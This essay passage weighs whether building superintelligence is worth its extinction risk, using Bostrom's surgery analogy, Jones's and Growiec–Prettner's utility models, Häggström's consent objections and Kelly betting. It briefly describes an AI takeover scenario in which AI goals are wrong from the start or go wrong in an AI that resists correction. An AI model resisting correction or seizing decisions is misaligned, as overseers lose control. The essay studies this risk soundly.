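The separate figures matter most when people disagree about the probability, as they do about AI. Growiec and Prettner list some guesses at the chance that AI causes human extinction. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton put it at 0% and about 50% respectively, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave figures of about 10 to 25% in interviews. With the utilities in the payoff table, building AI has an expected utility of 7 at LeCun's figure and 3.5 at Hinton's. The company heads' range includes the threshold of one in seven, so building AI is better than the status quo at 10%, with an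 expected utility of 6.3, and worse at 25%, with 5.25.

The other two policies are much less sensitive to such disagreements. The cautious version would still be worth about 6.2 if its risk were also two and a half times as high as its builders thought. The narrow tools would be worth 6.3 whoever was right about advanced AI. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a score of 0 can also redo the sum with a larger loss, but only if the report gives the probability of extinction separately.

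## Surgery and other ordinary gambles

A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation benefits from it only if she survives. Suppose she has severe heart disease and can expect to live one more year without surgery. With surgery, she has a 90% chance of living ten more years and a 10% chance of dying on the operating table. If she dies, nothing compensates her for the year she loses. Her gain and her loss fall in different states, as they do in the payoff table. Most people would still think she had good reason to have the surgery, since it gives her nine more years on average instead of one.

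### Income that stops at death

An annuity is a less dramatic example. The buyer hands over savings and receives an income for as long as she lives, and her heirs get nothing. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, Yaari (1965) showed that, under certain assumptions, someone with no heirs to provide for should put all her savings into annuities.

Suppose 100 retired people have each set aside $900 for next year, and ten of them will die before then. Someone who keeps her own money has $900 if she lives and leaves $900 if she dies. If all 100 pool their money for the survivors to share, the 90 survivors split $90,000 and receive $1,000 each. Anyone who doesn't care about leaving money behind gains $100 if she lives and gives up nothing she values.

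Yaari assumed that people maximise expected utility, that they are uncertain only about when they will die, and that annuities are fairly priced. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond (2003), in *Annuities and Individual Welfare*, relied on much weaker assumptions. Their argument holds if people can buy investments and annuities for every date and contingency, the buyer does not want to leave money behind, and annuities pay survivors more, after costs, than a similar investment would. So even someone who rejects the axioms of expected utility theory can have good reason to prefer a payment she gets only if she survives.

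The comparison with AI is limited, because buying an annuity does not make anyone more likely to die. The extra $100 also comes from the ten people who died, whereas extinction is a *correlated risk*, which kills everyone or no one. If the 100 people all lived or all died together, each survivor would only get her own $900 back. Davidoff and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the buyer is "small", so that prices are the same whether she lives or dies.

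A gamble is not necessarily a bad one just because its benefits and losses occur in different outcomes. Anyone who objects to the gamble on AI needs another reason, perhaps the size of the risk, what people would lose, or who makes the choice.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom proposes replacing the Russian roulette analogy with surgery. A roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, but people who decline to build superintelligence keep dying, about 170,000 a day. They are like a heart patient who declines surgery and runs a small risk of a fatal attack every day until one comes. Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

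His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the age of the median person. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

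(1 − x) × 1400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then gives people more life, adjusted for quality, when

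x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, leaving people 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 33.3% with no change in quality of life and 66.7% if life were twice as good. All these thresholds are far above the 14% in the payoff table, where people gained wealth rather than time.

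The 97% figure shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, under the model's assumptions. Those assumptions leave out a good deal, including how the gains and losses are distributed. When a reader took 97% as the level of risk that the model makes acceptable, Bostrom replied that this description could be highly misleading. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

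One of the omissions is discounting, which Bostrom's later models include by letting people care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today. His discounted model adds the discount rate to both m₀ and m₁ in the formula. With a rate of 0.03, this change alone lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%.

### Waiting for a safer operation

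A patient may put off surgery because a safer method is on its way, though she might die before it arrives. Bostrom's timing models treat AI in the same way. In the simplest of them, the risk of extinction starts at p₀ and safety research lowers it at a steady rate r, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt). A person alive today can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

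more years. The first term is the time she can expect to have before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that AI spares people and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does.

Waiting lengthens her expected life as long as research lowers the risk from AI faster than ordinary deaths use up the benefit. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

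(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2% of people would die of ordinary causes during that year and miss the benefits of a successful launch.

If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die before the launch, but average life expectancy at the start would be about 910 years, compared with 700 with an immediate launch. If the risk starts at 10%, as in the payoff table, the best delay is zero because the risk is already below 18.6%.

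The table gives Bostrom's figures for the best delay when research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions added in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
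| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The best delay depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, someone facing a 50% risk should wait only 1.7 years, because the work would soon be done. If it removed 0.1% a year, launching at once would be best in the simplest model, because waiting would lower the risk so little. Adding the 3% discount rate changes the best delay in that case to 142 years. Because its results vary this much, the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a launch date.

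In more elaborate versions, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to test, then slows as they run out of easy problems. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause lasts between a few months and a few years, or longer if the system keeps failing its safety tests.

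In the simplest model, the delay eventually ends. One reader worried that it never would, since people alive next year will also have about 40 years left and will also prefer to wait. But waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to a level that depends only on death rates and the speed of research, and research keeps lowering the risk towards that level.

A more serious difference is that a surgical patient can rely on her surgeon to wait, while nobody controls when the world gets superintelligence. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends, or a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. But people can, at least in principle, end a mistaken pause, and they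 cannot reverse extinction.

### Is humanity the patient?

Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, while the average person has 40 years. But Bostrom's formula depends only on the ratio between life expectancy without the gamble and life expectancy if it succeeds, so a patient with one year left who could gain 34 more would have the same 97% threshold as the average person. The prospect of living 1,400 years makes the average person's threshold that high, even though they are not close to death.

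The choice of baseline matters more when the gain from superintelligence is modest. Suppose ordinary medicine, or AI tools too narrow to threaten anyone, raised people's remaining years from 40 to 50 without superintelligence. The threshold would fall from 33.3% to 16.7% if superintelligence would give them 60 years, but only from 97.1% to 96.4% if it would give them 1,400.

Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing would justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live to see the launch. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. He answered that progress on longevity has been slow so far, which is a reason for doubt but not an estimate. His main delay estimates therefore depend on a pessimistic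 assumption about medicine that he has not defended in much detail.

He also writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is true of everyone now alive, but humanity has survived the death of every earlier generation. If humanity is the patient, its yearly risk of death is the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, which is surely far below 2.5%. Suppose that risk is 0.1% and a successful launch would remove it. Setting m₀ to 0.001 and m₁ to 0, with the same speed of research, lowers the risk at which to stop waiting from 18.6% to about 0.9%. If the risk from AI starts at 50%, the best delay becomes about 38 years instead of 9.

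An earlier model gave a similar result. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

The patient's death also leaves other people alive. If eight billion people each had a separate operation with a 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die and the rest would carry on with their families, work and countries. A 10% extinction risk from AI is a 10% chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is the same, so adding up expected life-years gives the same total in both cases. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, where he allows the probability in his formula to stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

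A reader concluded from that footnote that, under the simplest model, a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that the second plan would produce very unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses the reader's concern about future generations.

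Häggström cares about future generations, so he objects to Bostrom restricting the analysis to people now alive. He calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while publishing the calculations behind them. He also criticizes Bostrom for postponing the wider analysis, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before it is done.

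Bostrom argues that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He had already examined the other perspective in 2003 and showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. His defence justifies studying the question, but it also means that the short delays the paper supports are only part of the answer.

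Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a longer wait before launch. Suppose, as in a test one reader proposed, that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

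### Who agrees to the operation

A surgeon may operate because the patient has agreed. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi passenger travelling with two close relatives when a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, but five minutes is too small a gain for the example to show how much a large gain could outweigh. The driver, like the surgeon, does at least ask for consent before taking the risk.

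In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström admits that requiring the consent of everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, which he finds excessive. He asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

When another reader complained that the analysis ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that someone can still work out the trade-offs to help her decide. He thinks the same is true of AI, whoever should make that decision. This is a fair account of what a calculation is for, but it makes the analogy much less persuasive. Risky surgery seems acceptable largely because the patient agrees to it. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not excuse it by showing that the operation had raised her life expectancy.

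Häggström's majority would not fully restore the analogy either, since the other people on a ward cannot consent for a patient. A dying person who wants to take her chances with superintelligence could also reasonably complain that a ban lets cautious strangers decide for her. In a hospital, one patient can have an operation and another can refuse it, but AI that could kill everyone exposes the willing and the unwilling to the same risk.

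### What people would accept

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculations describe what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the question absurd. He thinks it would be paternalistic to tell such people that they misunderstand their own preferences, and he does not favour paternalism that offers long life at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

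Bostrom discusses some of these other preferences. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he suspects that the two preferences roughly cancel out. He also accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models therefore make each extra year worth less than the one before, using a formula from health economics in which the value of a life of L years is proportional to L^(1 − γ), with γ = 0.26.

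That setting, with γ at 0.26, still describes a bold person, who would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining life. By the same formula, without discounting, she would accept up to a 93% risk to live 1,400 more years instead of 40. The next table shows the results for more cautious people.

| Highest risk of death accepted to double remaining life | Highest risk accepted to go from 40 years to 1,400 |
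|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% (Bostrom's setting) | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk to double her remaining life should therefore refuse the 10% gamble in the payoff table, even for 1,400 years. Häggström's guess about the average person does not prove that people are this cautious, because people can be baffled by a gamble without having thought it through and refused it, and someone who has just received a fatal diagnosis might take the question more seriously. But his doubt is well placed, because the result depends on how much risk people would accept for a longer life, and we can't use a formula to decide that for them.

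A hospital study that Bostrom cites gives reason for some caution about his view that the old and ill should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Researchers asked patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in return for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up at most one month. Bostrom rightly takes this as evidence that life stays valuable in old age, but it is also evidence that people in poor health can be very reluctant to give up the time they have.

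### People who expect to die anyway

People who are likely to die soon may still take some gambles more readily. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) describe a *dead-anyway effect*. Money is usually worth more to a person if she lives, so the more likely she is to die, the more readily she gives it up. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything she owns on a small chance of a cure.

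In their worked example, a person with a wealth of 50 would pay 15.7 to cut her risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. If her risk started at 75%, the same formula implies she would pay about 25.5 for a cut of the same size. In their Russian roulette example, a rational player should pay more to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun when it holds four than when it holds only one, because with three bullets left she has an even chance of dying anyway. An opposing *high-payment effect* limits how much more she would pay, since each dollar she spends makes her poorer and the next one harder to give up.

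The effect can also reverse. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, consider a parent whose wealth is mostly future earnings, which disappear if she dies. Her family would then need her savings more than she needs them now, so a higher risk of death makes her less willing to spend them on reducing that risk. The evidence is also mixed. In one questionnaire study they cite, people mostly offered to pay more for the same reduction in risk when their starting risk was lower.

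The dead-anyway effect depends on a person's chance of dying before she can use what she gives up, so the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't by itself justify gambling freely on AI. At Bostrom's average risk of 2.5% a year, someone has a 97.5% chance of being alive to spend next year's money. If she has no heirs or insurance, Breyer and Felder's formula makes her willing to pay only about 2.6% more for a small gain in safety than if she were certain to survive the year. With a 10% chance of surviving, she would pay ten times as much as if survival were certain. Most people's ordinary risk of dying within a year is much closer to 2.5% than to 90%.

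The dead-anyway effect also concerns money, whereas people who gamble on AI risk their lives. A comparison of life expectancies already accounts for the fact that a person with six months to live has only six months to lose, so adding the effect would count her short life expectancy twice.

Something similar can happen when people expect AI to kill them whatever they do. Suppose a developer believes that rival projects carry a 50% risk of extinction and that its own would add a separate 10% risk. Its project then raises the total risk from 50% to 55%, since half the time everyone would have died anyway. This calculation is correct if the rivals' risk is fixed. But if every developer takes the others' projects as given, each can make its own contribution look small while together they create most of the danger.

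Pratt and Zeckhauser would correct for the dead-anyway effect when deciding how much a government should spend on saving lives. A dying patient spends freely because her own money has lost much of its value to her, but public money comes from everyone, and most people will survive and have other uses for it. The case for a correction is stronger with AI. A dying person who favours an early launch has little of her own life to lose, but the launch would also risk the lives of people who expect to live for decades.

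## How much risk a gain could outweigh

The payoff table gave a risk threshold of one in seven. A larger gain would raise the threshold, and a short formula shows by how much. With death scored at 0, building advanced AI has a higher expected utility than the status quo when

(1 − p) × u(survival) > u(status quo), so p < 1 − u(status quo)/u(survival).

The last expression is the threshold. For the payoff table, it is 1 − 6/7, or about 14.3%. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same formula, with years of life instead of utilities.

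The threshold is lower for anyone who scores extinction below 0. If extinction scored −10, success would be 17 points better than extinction but still only one point better than the status quo, so the threshold would be 1/17, or 5.9%.

### A ceiling on utility

If utility has no ceiling, a large enough gain can push the threshold arbitrarily close to 100%. If life today has a utility of 6, survival with a utility of 600 would justify a risk of up to 99%. But if utility has a maximum ū, the threshold cannot exceed 1 − u(status quo)/ū. With a maximum of 7, no amount of wealth could justify a 15% risk of extinction.

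Above that level, the strong conclusion is true, and no dividend of this kind could justify the risk. Below it, a large enough dividend could still outweigh the risk. The limit exists because extra wealth is worth less to people the more they have, not because the dividend is paid only if humanity survives.

### Where the 6 and the 7 come from

Jones's results depend heavily on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. The utility of consuming c times today's average is

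u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and rises towards zero as people get richer, so utility can never exceed ū. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit.

To find ū, Jones uses the value of a year of life, which is about six times average consumption of $40,000. That estimate spreads around $10 million for a 40-year-old's life over 40 remaining years. In the model, the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption is

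v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. At today's average, c and u′(c) both equal 1, so v(1) is the same as u(1), and life today has a utility of 6. If γ = 2, then u(1) = ū − 1, which makes the ceiling 7. The ceiling is 6.5 if γ = 3 and 106 if γ = 1.01.

The $10 million reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, such as $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Jones's formula extends this to risks a thousand times larger, so its results are reliable only if that extension is valid.

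Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2 and a status quo that never improves, the highest possible threshold is 1/(7c), where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. That is 29% at half the average and 1.4% at ten times the average. But below a seventh of the average, or about $5,700 a year, Jones's formula gives life a negative utility, which implies that people would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and would disagree, so a formula fitted to Americans cannot be used to determine what risk the world's poor should accept.

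### Ordinary growth halves the threshold

The threshold of 1/7 comes from comparing infinite wealth with a world that never gets richer. Jones's fuller model compares infinite wealth with a world in which consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. He adds up utility over all future years, discounting later years by 2% a year. One percentage point of that rate reflects impatience, after an allowance for new births, and the other reflects each person's 1% yearly risk of death.

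At that rate, a constant utility of 7 for ever adds up to 7/0.02 = 350, and a constant 6 adds up to 300. The threshold for infinite consumption would then be 1 − 300/350, which is 1/7 again. But with 2% growth and γ = 2, people without AI would get

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

Ordinary growth would therefore bring half the benefit anyway, and the threshold falls to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If AI raised growth to 10% a year instead of making everyone infinitely rich, the total would be 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7, and the threshold would be 4.9%.

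The table gives the thresholds for different values of γ. Jones reports three of the rows, and the row for γ = 1.5 comes from putting that value into his equation.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
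| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the first two columns of results, the acceptable extinction risk depends almost entirely on γ. Near γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds about as much utility as the last, so people should accept a one-in-three risk for faster growth. At γ = 3, even infinite consumption is not worth a 3% risk. Once γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk is about the same for infinite consumption as for 10% growth, because people who get 10% richer every year soon come close to the upper limit on utility anyway.

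Jones is wary of a γ of 1 or less because it would make infinite consumption worth any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner give a better reason, that most estimates of how people treat risk put γ above 1. But these estimates vary widely, and the threshold for 10% growth falls from 10% at γ = 1.5 to 1.9% at γ = 3.

People also differ in how much risk they will take, and the people who build AI may not be typical. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that risk-tolerant entrepreneurs may be more willing than the average person to take these gambles. Growiec and Prettner have the same worry about political leaders and the heads of AI companies, who might also feel that competition forces them to go ahead.

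### Longer life

The last two columns of the table show the case where AI also halves everyone's yearly risk of death, from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This raises the threshold to between 27% and 30% when γ is 2 or 3. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra money loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

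Halving mortality lowers the discount rate on future utility from 2% to 1.5%, so a constant utility of 7 adds up to 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 7/0.02 = 350. With γ = 2, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI didn't speed up growth at all, so most of the 29% in the table comes from longer life rather than greater wealth.

The total has a maximum here too, because later years still count for less. If AI made everyone infinitely rich and ended ordinary death, the total would be 7/0.01 = 700. The threshold would be 1 − 325/700, or about 54%.

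Jones describes the existential risk as "partially offset by increasing life expectancy in the good state of the world". He uses "offset" to mean "outweigh", not "compensate for".

The larger doubt is whether a person's death and humanity's extinction can be measured in the same units. Jones's model, like Bostrom's formula, treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones admits that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the thresholds.

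In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner give one reason for the difference. For people who care about their descendants, having children offers some protection against their own death but none against extinction. Such people should therefore accept less extinction risk than Jones's table suggests in exchange for a longer life. This reasoning wouldn't apply to people who care only about their own survival.

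### Giving the future more weight

Jones finds that people who care a great deal about future generations would accept only tiny risks of extinction if AI brings only wealth. He lowers the discount rate so that, without AI, the weight on later years falls by 0.55% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 2, the threshold for infinite consumption then drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off as infinite wealth could, so AI only brings the benefit forward, whereas extinction would destroy a very long future.

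If AI also halves mortality, the result reverses and the threshold rises from 30% to 91%. The weight given to later years falls by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% with it. Constant utility forever is therefore worth about 182 years of that utility without AI and 2,000 years with it.

One of this result's two weak points is that Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain comes from adding people. He answers with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and future years count as much as present ones. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and someone who wants the largest total of well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%. That supports his claim that longer lives can justify large risks, but 50% is well below 91%.

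The more important weak point is Jones's assumption that without AI, mortality would stay at 1% a year forever. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality, but 30 years later than AI, the threshold would be lower. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption from AI, it would fall from 30% to about 17% in the baseline case, and from 91% to about 14% in the case with less discounting. Discounting the future less therefore supports a large gamble only if people could not get the longer lives without AI, or would have to wait a very long time for them.

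### Why another model allows only 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner's model gives much lower thresholds than Jones's. They describe the future as a series of forks. AI able to do all economically valuable work may or may not arrive, and it may or may not take over the important decisions. If it does take over, its goals may be wrong from the start, with probability p₃. If they are right at first, they may go wrong later in an AI that resists correction, with probability p₄. Once AI has taken over, the probability of doom is

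p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If each of the two probabilities is 10%, the total is 19%. Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, people cannot get the largest gains while staying in charge.

In the main case of the paper's April 2026 version, growth is 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The paper finds that people should then accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. This limit would be about 45% with γ = 1 and about 0.001% with γ = 2.

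The 0.28% depends mostly on an assumption about the value of life, so these figures are a weaker case for caution than they seem. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ = 1.5, utility is already at 99.5% of its ceiling, so even enormous growth adds almost nothing. In their model, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million, which is more than the usual US estimate for a person's whole remaining life.

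People's ordinary choices suggest that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If the model used that value, people today would consume 16 times what they need to survive, and the risk threshold would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Defending the lower figure therefore requires defending a far higher value of life than those choices suggest.

In the model's main case, people should accept even certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This result is almost the same as the 0.28% limit, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens more than 196 years from now accounts for about 0.28% of the future's total weight. People who think their distant descendants matter as much as they do should reject both figures.

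Growiec and Prettner write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their figures show this only when γ is 1 or less. With γ = 1 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. With γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, which agrees with Jones's result for an AI that brings only wealth.

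They also consider a danger that keeps growing as people get richer, for example because an AI ignores the side effects of growth. If the yearly risk of extinction rises without limit, handing control to AI is never justified in their main case. If it levels off, people should accept at most about 0.009% a year.

### The Faust parameter

Some people simply name the risk they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter". He was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote this.

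Some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the actual danger. He later gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. But he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. If he is right about both, AI doesn't raise the total risk of extinction, so its other benefits have no added risk to outweigh.

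Growiec and Prettner doubt that removing other extinction dangers could justify much risk from AI, because they think those dangers are small. They put humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more counting only natural dangers, and perhaps ten or a hundred times less counting nuclear and biological weapons too. Even a lifespan of a few thousand years, the low end of that range, means a risk of only a few percent per century.

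Under Jones's formula, a fairly small gain would offset a 2% risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and a status quo that never improves, a permanent 14% rise in consumption would be enough. People who find that shocking either value a year of life at more than the six years' consumption assumed here or think that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths.

Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter. He notes that even a one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't treat that as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses can lead to strange conclusions. He is confident only that his limit is far below the present risk, which he puts above 10%, and that developers should have to show the risk is small before releasing a model.

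### The same limit, applied again and again

Häggström also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's models too. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, the risk from each would have to be about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

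This calculation assumes that each release brings a new 2% risk to people who have survived all the earlier ones. The releases might instead share a single danger, such as a flaw in a training method that every company uses. Surviving the first release would then be good evidence that the later ones were safe, and the total risk might stay close to 2%. But later models will be more capable, so they could do things that earlier ones couldn't.

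Expected utility theory doesn't support a fixed risk limit for each release either. With γ = 2 and a status quo that never improves, no amount of wealth could justify a total risk above 14.3%, and eight releases at 2% each carry a total risk of 14.9%. Each equal percentage gain in consumption also adds less utility than the one before. If a 14% rise just justifies a first risk of 2%, a second 14% rise would justify only about 1.7%.

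The simplest model in Jones's paper gives a rule for when to stop running an advanced AI. Suppose each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is then 10, so another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. A year of life starts out worth 6 times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

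With γ = 2, it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so people should switch the AI off after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. With γ = 1, they should run it for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, at a total risk of one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, which is below 6, and they should never switch the AI on. With γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk therefore changes the best choice from 40 years to none, but nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

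This model assumes the economy doesn't grow without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends Jones's work, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year once the AI is off. With that change, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another people should no longer start it.

### Risks below the threshold

A risk can be low enough to accept and still be worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers how much people should pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. If we value the rest of an average American's life at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000).

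How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money would buy. In Jones's main case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and people could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if they care nothing for future generations. If the risk is only 0.5%, they should spend 8.3%.

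Jones is guessing how effective the spending would be, so he also tries a wide range of values for that and the other uncertain figures. The best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP, though it falls to zero in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. A 1% risk is below every threshold in Jones's earlier table, so someone who uses his figures to argue that AI is worth building at that risk should also be willing to spend a substantial share of GDP on making it safer.

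## Decision rules that give ruin extra weight

The thresholds so far come from expected utility theory, under which a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough risk of extinction. Other decision rules treat the loss of everything as a special case. If one of them were right for deciding whether to build AI, the strong conclusion that no dividend could justify the risk might be true after all.

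### Kelly betting

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who bets repeatedly at even odds and whose inside information lets him win each bet with a probability above one half. If he stakes everything every time, his expected wealth grows as fast as possible. But one loss leaves him with nothing, and if he plays forever he is certain to go broke.

Suppose he instead bets a fixed fraction f of whatever he has. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over a long series of bets, his wealth grows fastest if he chooses f to maximise the average logarithm of his wealth after each bet, which means maximising

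q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f).

The best fraction is f = 2q − 1.

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) applies this to AI. He starts with someone who has $1,000 and guesses coin flips correctly 75% of the time. If she bets everything on each of five flips, she ends with about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76% chance of ending with nothing. Under Kelly's formula, she bets half her money each time. Her wealth then typically grows by about 14% per flip, and she never loses all of it.

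Alexander thinks science and technology are very good bets, and that society mostly recovered from the bad ones, such as leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he writes that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%". If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly, a few people probably die in accidents and everyone else becomes richer and safer. If they try ten technologies like AI with the same odds, humanity has one chance in 1,024 of surviving.

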